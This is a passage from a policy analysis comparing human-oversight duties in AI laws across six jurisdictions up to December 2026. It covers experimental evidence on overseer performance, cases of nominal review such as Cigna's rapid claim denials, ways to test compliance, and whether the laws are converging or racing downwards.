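Berger and colleagues found that the pair performed 0.17 standard deviations below the better partner without feedback and 0.12 above with it, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained itself, with the pair 0.31 below without feedback and 0.30 above with it. This would explain Green's finding that explanations backfire, since people find it hard to judge explanations when they never learn which ones were right. However, the comparison is between different studies,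 and those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

A newer set of experiments varied feedback directly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Participants who did not see the correct answers could not tell these two chatbots apart, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

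Many overseers don't find out whether their decisions were right. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a credit officer who wrongly confirms a refusal doesn't learn of the mistake. The bank would have to create that feedback, for example by having a second officer re-examine a sample of decisions without seeing the score. None of the duties scored on the six-item scale expressly requires this.

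There is less evidence that giving overseers authority and time makes oversight more effective. The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that formal permission to override a system achieves little if staff think their employer would rather they didn't. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) also points out that most studies are short and take place in laboratories. Real overseers do the job for months alongside other work, so boredom and habit could make their results worse than the experiments suggest, or familiarity with a system could make them better.

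### Reviews in name only

Firms can formally comply with a strict rule while reviewing almost nothing. ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's system let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

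A doctor signed these denials, so anyone classifying the oversight only by who decides and when would have called it strict. Two Cigna members sued in California, arguing that state rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. A signature after 1.2 seconds could not meet the standard in California's later law, SB 1120.

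European courts have had to decide when a person's role in a decision is too small to count as human involvement. In the Netherlands, drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its risk team had investigated and that two employees had to agree. An Amsterdam court accepted this argument in March 2021, but the court of appeal rejected it in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act.

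The *SCHUFA* case began when a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked the German credit agency SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, and the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision. The ruling depended on how closely outcomes followed the score, which is easier to measure than the staff actions that decided the Amsterdam appeal.

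### Checklists or planted errors?

An authority can check whether oversight works by inspecting documents or testing people. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare these approaches for Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In a performance test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

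A checklist costs little, and an auditor can use the same one at many firms, but the radiologists above, and perhaps even Cigna's doctors, could have passed it. Performance tests need specialists in human behaviour, and their results may not apply in other workplaces. Firms might also have to repeat the tests whenever the system or the staff changed. Langer and colleagues do not estimate the cost of either approach.

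Suppose a bank tests its officers by planting 50 wrong recommendations, each hidden among nine sound ones to keep the test realistic (the figures are invented). At 15 minutes a file, reviewing all 500 files would take 125 hours of officers' time, plus the work of preparing the cases. If the officers caught 40 of the errors, the detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Planting only ten errors would cut the review time to 25 hours but widen the margin to about 25 points, too wide to tell good oversight from mediocre.

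The bank would also have to count how often officers rejected sound recommendations. Otherwise, an officer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

That cost is reasonable for a large lender but heavy for a small one. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing performance where the answers are unclear. Records could narrow the gap further. In its comment on Colorado's rules, Contestability asked for notes made at the time of review that show what the reviewer actually considered. Software can also log how long each file was open at almost no cost. Such logs alone would have exposed the 1.2-second reviews, but they would not have revealed the problem with the radiologists' reviews, because the radiologists did look at every image.

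### Enforcement up to December 2026

Most of the newer duties could not have led to a fine by December 2026, because they did not yet apply or, in South Korea, because fines were on hold. Of the duties scored on the six-item scale, only China's Article 24 and California's SB 1120 applied and carried penalties that authorities could impose.

Europe's record of enforcing human oversight comes from the GDPR. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest its algorithms' decisions about them. The fine also covered other breaches, so it does not show how much of the penalty was for the lack of human intervention. In the Uber case, drivers won access to information about how the company had made its decisions. When Uber failed to comply fully, an Amsterdam court in October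 2023 ordered it to pay €584,000.

In both cases the authorities or courts examined what happened in practice as well as the company's description of its procedure. But they acted after riders and drivers had lost work.

### Which of the six items matters most?

The evidence best supports the capability requirement, mainly at its top grade, where overseers must have support and authority as well as competence. Competence alone did not protect the experienced radiologists or the trained doctors.

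People need the power to change a decision in order to correct it, but that power is not enough to make oversight effective. In nearly all these experiments, participants still made mistakes even though they could reject the AI's advice.

Timing probably deserves less weight than its three points suggest. Prior approval stops a bad decision only if the reviewer notices that it is bad, and Cigna's doctors approved each denial in advance. Whether reviewers form their own judgement first may matter more, but the six-item scale doesn't measure this. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they recorded their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's.

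None of the experiments is relevant to a law's force or scope, which determine who gets oversight rather than how well the overseer performs. Enforcement affects performance indirectly by giving firms a reason to pay for time and support, but fining them for missing signatures would only lead them to collect more signatures.

If capability counts twice, the EU stays first with 20 points and Brazil's bill stays second with 16. Colorado's 2026 clause now ties with SB 1120 at 15, and South Korea, with 12, falls below California's ADMT rules, with 13. The scale does not measure feedback, so no law gains points for it.

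## Are the laws converging, diverging or racing?

The laws remain about as far apart as they were at the end of 2024, and the evidence for a race between governments is weak. The average text score for six jurisdictions rose from 10.0 to 10.7 out of 18 by December 2026, while the spread hardly changed. Governments changed the starting dates and penalties more than the wording, and mostly gave domestic reasons.

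### What each pattern would look like

Policies converge when they become more alike over time. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure this by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Policies are converging if it falls and diverging if it rises. Every country could tighten its rules by the same amount, which would raise average strictness without making the rules more similar.

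Knill's *Introduction* (2005) to a journal issue on convergence lists three other measures: whether laggards catch up with leaders, whether countries change places in a ranking, and whether they move closer to a model. The last one best suits the claim that other countries are copying the EU. The measures can conflict, since laggards can change more than leaders without reducing the overall spread. Plümper and Schneider (2009) argue that researchers who rely on variance are likely to reach wrong conclusions. A review of the field, *Is There Convergence in Convergence Research?* (Heichel, Pape and Sommerer, 2005), found that studies often disagreed about the extent of convergence and differed too much in subject, region, period and method to support an overall verdict.

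Showing that governments are racing also requires evidence of why they acted. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes a "race to the bottom" as governments weakening their rules to attract or keep investment. Scholars call this the "Delaware effect", after the US state that won companies' registrations with rules that suited their managers. The opposite, the "California effect", pushes governments towards stricter rules. Firms that must meet strict rules to sell in a large, rich market may then want the same rules at home, where their competitors have not yet adapted.

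| Pattern | Standard deviation | Average | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Falls | Can move either way | None |
| Spread of the EU model | Usually falls | Usually rises | Other laws adopt the EU's duties |
| Divergence | Rises | Can move either way | None |
| Race downwards | Falls | Falls | Governments loosen rules because rivals' rules are laxer |
| Race upwards | Falls | Rises | Governments tighten rules because rivals' rules are stricter |

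The political scientist Miles Kahler, whom Vogel and Kagan cite, argued that the case for a race to the bottom is weak if policies are not converging. But convergence alone does not show a race to the bottom, because governments can also adopt similar rules when they face the same problem, copy each other, follow a treaty or give in to a stronger power.

### Averages and spread since 2024

The calculation uses one duty for each jurisdiction. Article 24 of the data-protection law represents China, and Colorado's general clause represents the US states. Japan counts as 0 throughout because it had no binding duty before or after passing its AI Act.

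On 31 December 2024, the text scores were 17 for the EU, 14 for Brazil's bill, 11 for South Korea, 10 for China, 8 for Colorado and 0 for Japan. The average was 10, and the population standard deviation was 5.32.

By December 2026, Colorado's score had risen from 8 to 12 and the other five scores had not changed. The total was 64 and the average was 10.67. The squared distances from the average added up to 167.3, which gives a standard deviation of 5.28.

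| Date | Text, with Brazil's bill: average (standard deviation) | Text, Brazil counted as 0: average (standard deviation) | Applied score: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2024 | 10.00 (5.32) | 7.67 (6.07) | 1.67 (3.73) |
| 31 Dec 2025 | 10.00 (5.32) | 7.67 (6.07) | 1.67 (3.73) |
| 6 Dec 2026 | 10.67 (5.28) | 8.33 (6.29) | 3.33 (4.71) |
| 31 Dec 2027, as scheduled | 10.67 (5.28) | 8.33 (6.29) | 8.33 (6.29) |

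Whether the laws appear to diverge depends heavily on the start date. At the end of 2023, China was the only one of the six jurisdictions with an enacted duty that counts here, so the average for enacted texts was 1.67 and the standard deviation 3.73. Both rose sharply in 2024, when the EU, Colorado and South Korea adopted their laws. Starting the comparison a year earlier, at the end of 2023, therefore shows a surge of legislation that made the jurisdictions less alike.

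The applied average doubled between the end of 2025 and December 2026 because South Korea's human oversight duty took effect. The spread also grew. Holzinger and Knill would classify this combination as divergence with movement in the same direction. If legislators keep to their timetables, both figures will rise again by the end of 2027.

Without the EU's postponement, the applied average in December 2026 would have been 6.17 and the standard deviation 6.59. The delay therefore made the laws in force more similar, but only by keeping the EU at zero with Japan, Brazil and Colorado, which is not progress towards a common standard.

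China's figure comes from a data-protection law, while the EU's leaves out the GDPR. Giving the EU 10 points for the GDPR's Article 22 until the AI Act's duties start would raise the applied average to 3.33 at the end of 2024 and 5.00 in December 2026. The spread would still grow, from 4.71 to 5.00.

### What six jurisdictions cannot prove

The whole change in the text scores comes from one law, and a small disagreement about how to score that law can reverse the trend. If a coder decides that both Colorado acts cover state agencies, each clause gains a point for scope, and the standard deviation rises from 5.27 to 5.34 instead of falling from 5.32 to 5.28. Counting Brazil as 0 until its bill becomes law also turns the slight fall into a rise.

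One of South Korea's 11 points comes from a decree that the government had not yet drafted in 2024. Without that point, the standard deviation for 2024 would be 5.30, which makes no practical difference.

The six are also a poor sample of the world's countries. They are included because they have prominent AI laws or bills, so they are weak evidence about countries that never legislated. They are not independent cases either, since Brazil's first bill drew on the EU's. The averages give Colorado the same weight as the EU, although the EU has roughly 75 times as many people. Six cases are also too few for a statistical test to distinguish competition from copying, or from legislatures reacting to the same technology.

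### Agreement on words, disagreement on penalties

Laws can use the same terms but have little else in common. Holzinger and Knill, in *Theoretical framework*, expect governments to agree most readily on having a policy at all, less readily on the type of instrument, and least readily on its exact settings. Countries count as similar on the first point if they all respond to a problem, whereas a limit or a fine can be set at many different values.

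Oversight law fits this expectation fairly well. The EU and Brazil share the term "high-risk", and the Chinese and Brazilian data-protection laws echo the GDPR's "solely" automated decisions. But Colorado has moved away from European terms, replacing its 2024 act on "high-risk" systems with one that uses California's term "automated decision-making technology".

The jurisdictions fall into two groups on when human oversight must happen, and the groups have not changed since 2024. The EU, South Korea and Brazil's bill call for a person to oversee the system as it runs, while China and Colorado call for a person to step in after someone objects. The average timing score was 1.33 out of 3 in both 2024 and 2026, with a standard deviation of 0.75.

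Penalties differ more. The average enforcement score stayed at 2, with a standard deviation of 1.15, which understates the gap between the EU's turnover-based fines and South Korea's small fixed ones. The scores also leave out several changes since 2024, nearly all of which made enforcement milder: the EU's lower cap on fines for mid-sized firms, South Korea's suspension of fines, and Colorado's 60 days to correct a breach.

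Apart from power, the overseer's capability is the only item whose average changed. Colorado's new requirements for reviewers raised it from 1.0 to 1.5, and the standard deviation rose from 1.15 to 1.26. Only Colorado made this change, but it is more valuable than its size suggests, because the experimental evidence is stronger for well-supported overseers than for any other feature on the scale.

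### The reasons governments gave

If governments are racing to loosen their AI laws, the reasons decision-makers give should show it. For example, a minister might point to a rival's lighter rules or warn that firms will leave. The next table sorts the stated reasons for five decisions into five categories: rivals' rules, compliance cost, missing standards, litigation and federal pressure.

| Decision | Stated reason | Category |
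|---|---|---|
| EU postpones its high-risk rules | Late standards and national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected | Missing standards; compliance cost |
| Colorado replaces its 2024 act | The governor had worried about the act's effect on the technology industry | Compliance cost; litigation and federal pressure in the background |
| South Korea suspends fines | Firms need time to prepare | Compliance cost |
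| Japan relies on guidance | Japan should be the friendliest country for developing and using AI | International rivalry, but no particular rival's rules |
| Brazil's Chamber postpones its vote | The Chamber's president wanted an agreement with the Senate first | None of the five |

The EU's reason is the easiest to check, since most of the standards were still missing in late October 2026. Their absence explains why legislators postponed these particular duties and left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Rivalry was also part of the background, since the Commission presented its wider simplification programme as a way to make European companies more competitive.

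Colorado's doubts about its 2024 AI act came before the pressure from Washington. Governor Polis signed the act with stated reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed it in August 2025, months before the president's order on state AI laws and xAI's lawsuit. The order and the lawsuit may have sped up the act's replacement in May 2026, but they cannot have caused the first delay.

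Japan comes closest to showing a competitive motive, because being the "friendliest" country means being friendlier than the others. But it had no oversight duty to loosen, and it chose not to create one.

Brazil's postponement had more to do with parliamentary procedure than with outside influence, and an election followed. The earlier rewrite of the bill is better evidence of outside influence, since Senator Gomes expressly presented his text as further from Europe's precautionary approach. But he was distancing Brazil from a stricter law, and he did not cite any rival country that had relaxed its law.

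Stated reasons can be unreliable, because a government that weakens protection to attract investment has a strong incentive to describe this as saving firms unnecessary cost. Vogel and Kagan discuss a subtler possibility, a "political drag effect", in which fear of losing competitiveness stops governments from adopting rules as strict as their citizens want. Text scores cannot detect this effect, because they cover only the clauses that legislators wrote.

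### The president's order on state AI laws

US states face pressure from the federal government. Republicans in Congress had failed to pass a ban on enforcing state AI laws and were trying again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeals no state law. It instructs federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

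- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list lose part of their federal broadband funding, and agencies may attach similar conditions to other grants.
- The communications regulator must consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules.
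- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, must explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- White House advisers must draft a bill overriding state laws that conflict with the order, with exceptions that include child safety and states' own use of AI.

The order complains that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. It cites Colorado's 2024 act as an example of forced bias because the act bans algorithmic discrimination.

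The order's complaints do not include human oversight. Its argument about truthful outputs is unlikely to be used against a rule like California's SB 1120, because a doctor who rejects a software recommendation does not make the model change its output. But the order's general test is whether a law is more than "minimally burdensome", and an administration could stretch that test to cover almost any requirement that firms employ reviewers.

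### What followed the order

The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026 but had not appeared by late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI act on 9 April, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. The department argued that the act denied people equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but permitted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appears to be the first federal attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down.

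Colorado replaced the act three weeks later, before any court had ruled. The legislature dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which the Justice Department had attacked, and wrote a stricter clause on human review. Federal pressure may have shaped the new act, but it did not weaken that clause.

In July, the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal law would impliedly override an act like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

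By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft contained a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still make rules for deployers. In November, Trahan proposed also keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal one does. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

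Under this wording, the main state oversight duties would survive because they bind organisations that use AI to make decisions. These duties include Colorado's human review requirement, California's requirement to offer an opt-out or appeal, and the insurance laws. The main risk is that courts would read "developer" broadly enough to include a bank or insurer that builds its own system.

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued that inconsistent state rules cost small firms most and may drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

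Schruers's argument is stronger for product design than for human review. A developer cannot easily build a different model for each state, but an insurer facing a dozen differently worded laws could meet the core requirement of nearly all of them by having a competent clinician decide every denial.

The threat to withhold broadband money resembles what Holzinger and Knill call imposition, in which a more powerful body makes a government adopt a policy, often in exchange for funds. Colorado's legislators were dealing with the federal government, not trying to set weaker rules than Texas.

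### A race downwards?

Several events could be evidence of a race. Within about a year, the EU postponed its duties, South Korea suspended its fines, Colorado dropped most of its 2024 act, and China removed the human takeover provision from its chatbot rules. Brazil's bill had already lost its strictest oversight clauses. The American order states that the country is in a race and that its companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win.

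The trend in these changes is real, but it is not a race between laws. China, the rival that most worries the US government, has had a right to refuse automated decisions since 2021, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. If the United States were matching China's rules on this point, it would be adding a federal duty. None of the five decisions in the table above cites a competitor's move to a laxer oversight rule.

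There are also economic reasons to expect little competition here. Holzinger and Knill explain that rivalry tends to weaken rules about how firms produce things, because those rules raise costs and firms can threaten to move. A deployer's duty to provide trained reviewers is such a rule. But a bank that lends to people in Munich cannot escape EU law by moving its credit department to Tokyo, and review on request costs little when few applicants ask for it. Vogel and Kagan report that environmental rules also had little effect on where firms chose to locate.

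AI developers can move more easily than banks, so it is more plausible that governments would compete to attract them. That competition would first affect duties on providers, which Colorado's new act cut back and the FRONTIER Act would partly remove from state control.

### Is the EU's model spreading?

The EU's influence is clearest in how other countries draft their laws. Brazil's original bill repeated much of Article 14, and South Korea, like the EU, attaches its supervision duty to a list of sensitive uses. The provider's duty could also spread through trade. A supplier that has to build an override and a stop button for European customers has little reason to remove them for customers elsewhere, and may even want other countries to require them of its competitors. This process, known as the California effect, works best for rules about products.

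The gap between the EU's text score and the others' gives some support for convergence. The other five jurisdictions were on average 8.4 points below the EU in 2024 and 7.6 points below in 2026. But Colorado accounts for all of the narrowing, and its score rose even though its law became less like the EU's. It dropped risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the "high-risk" label, and gained points by describing the reviewer in more detail.

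The Brazilian Senate also moved away from the EU's wording. The EU's oversight duties under Article 14 will not apply to anyone until December 2027, so legislators who borrow from them before then cannot learn from how they work in practice.

### Lasting differences

Most of the differences come from how each government already regulates, which a new draft will not change. Japan relies on guidance and on laws for single sectors. China built its AI rules around content and state supervision of companies. US states regulate insurers and doctors under powers they have held for generations, and have no general data-protection law like the GDPR to build on. Knill notes that countries adopt policies from abroad more readily when these fit their existing institutions.

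The figures fit this reading better than convergence. The standard deviation of the text scores stayed at about 5.3 on an 18-point scale, and neither the split over timing nor Japan's position changed. Experience elsewhere makes this unsurprising, since the essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* found, on balance, that national rules stayed different even as many became stricter.

Two years is a short time, though. Brazil may enact its bill, South Korea is revising its Act, and Japan has to review its own. Any of these could widen or narrow the gap between the strictest and loosest laws more than everything since 2024 has.

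### Correcting the first laws

Even supporters of the first AI laws could see faults in them. The EU set a start date for duties before the technical standards for them existed. Colorado's 2024 clause promised human review without saying what the reviewer had to know or be able to do. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the replacement as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes a similar change in other states, where governors vetoed broad bills and legislators came back with narrower ones.

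A government would also call weakening its law a "correction", so a change should count as one only if it repairs the fault and keeps the protection. Colorado's clause on human review meets this test, but the act as a whole does not, because the legislature removed the duty to assess a system's impact instead of repairing it. EPIC complained at the time that the replacement lost "many important safety and testing requirements".

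Late standards are a good reason for the EU to delay the duties, but not to extend the exemption for older systems. Legislators could have delayed the duties and still set a deadline for those systems to comply, as they did for systems intended for public authorities.

South Korea's grace period is harder to judge. If the ministry uses it to define supervision and decide who counts as an operator, firms will know what they have to do when fines begin. If the ministry only extends it, firms still can't be fined for neglecting supervision, even after defying an order.

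### New insurance laws as counter-evidence

The state laws on insurance denials are evidence against a general decline in human oversight. California passed its law in 2024. Four more states followed in 2025 and seven in 2026, all seven after the president's order. Two of the twelve laws were in effect at the end of 2025 and nine by December 2026, and the last three take effect in January 2027. Knill describes a common pattern in which a few governments adopt a new policy, many follow, and the pace then slows. The insurance laws still seem to be in the second stage.

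If SB 1120, rather than Colorado's general act, represents the US states, the average text score is 10.83 in both 2024 and 2026, and the spread doesn't change. The applied average rises from 1.67 at the end of 2024 to 3.83 a year later and 5.50 in December 2026.

The order did not stop other legislation either. In the ABC News report, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including bills by Republicans. Illinois, Maine and Colorado have also restricted AI in therapy.

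These laws show that not all legislators are taking people out of decisions. They are weaker evidence about oversight in general, because hiring and credit have no counterpart to the licensing rules and medical lobbying that helped these laws pass.
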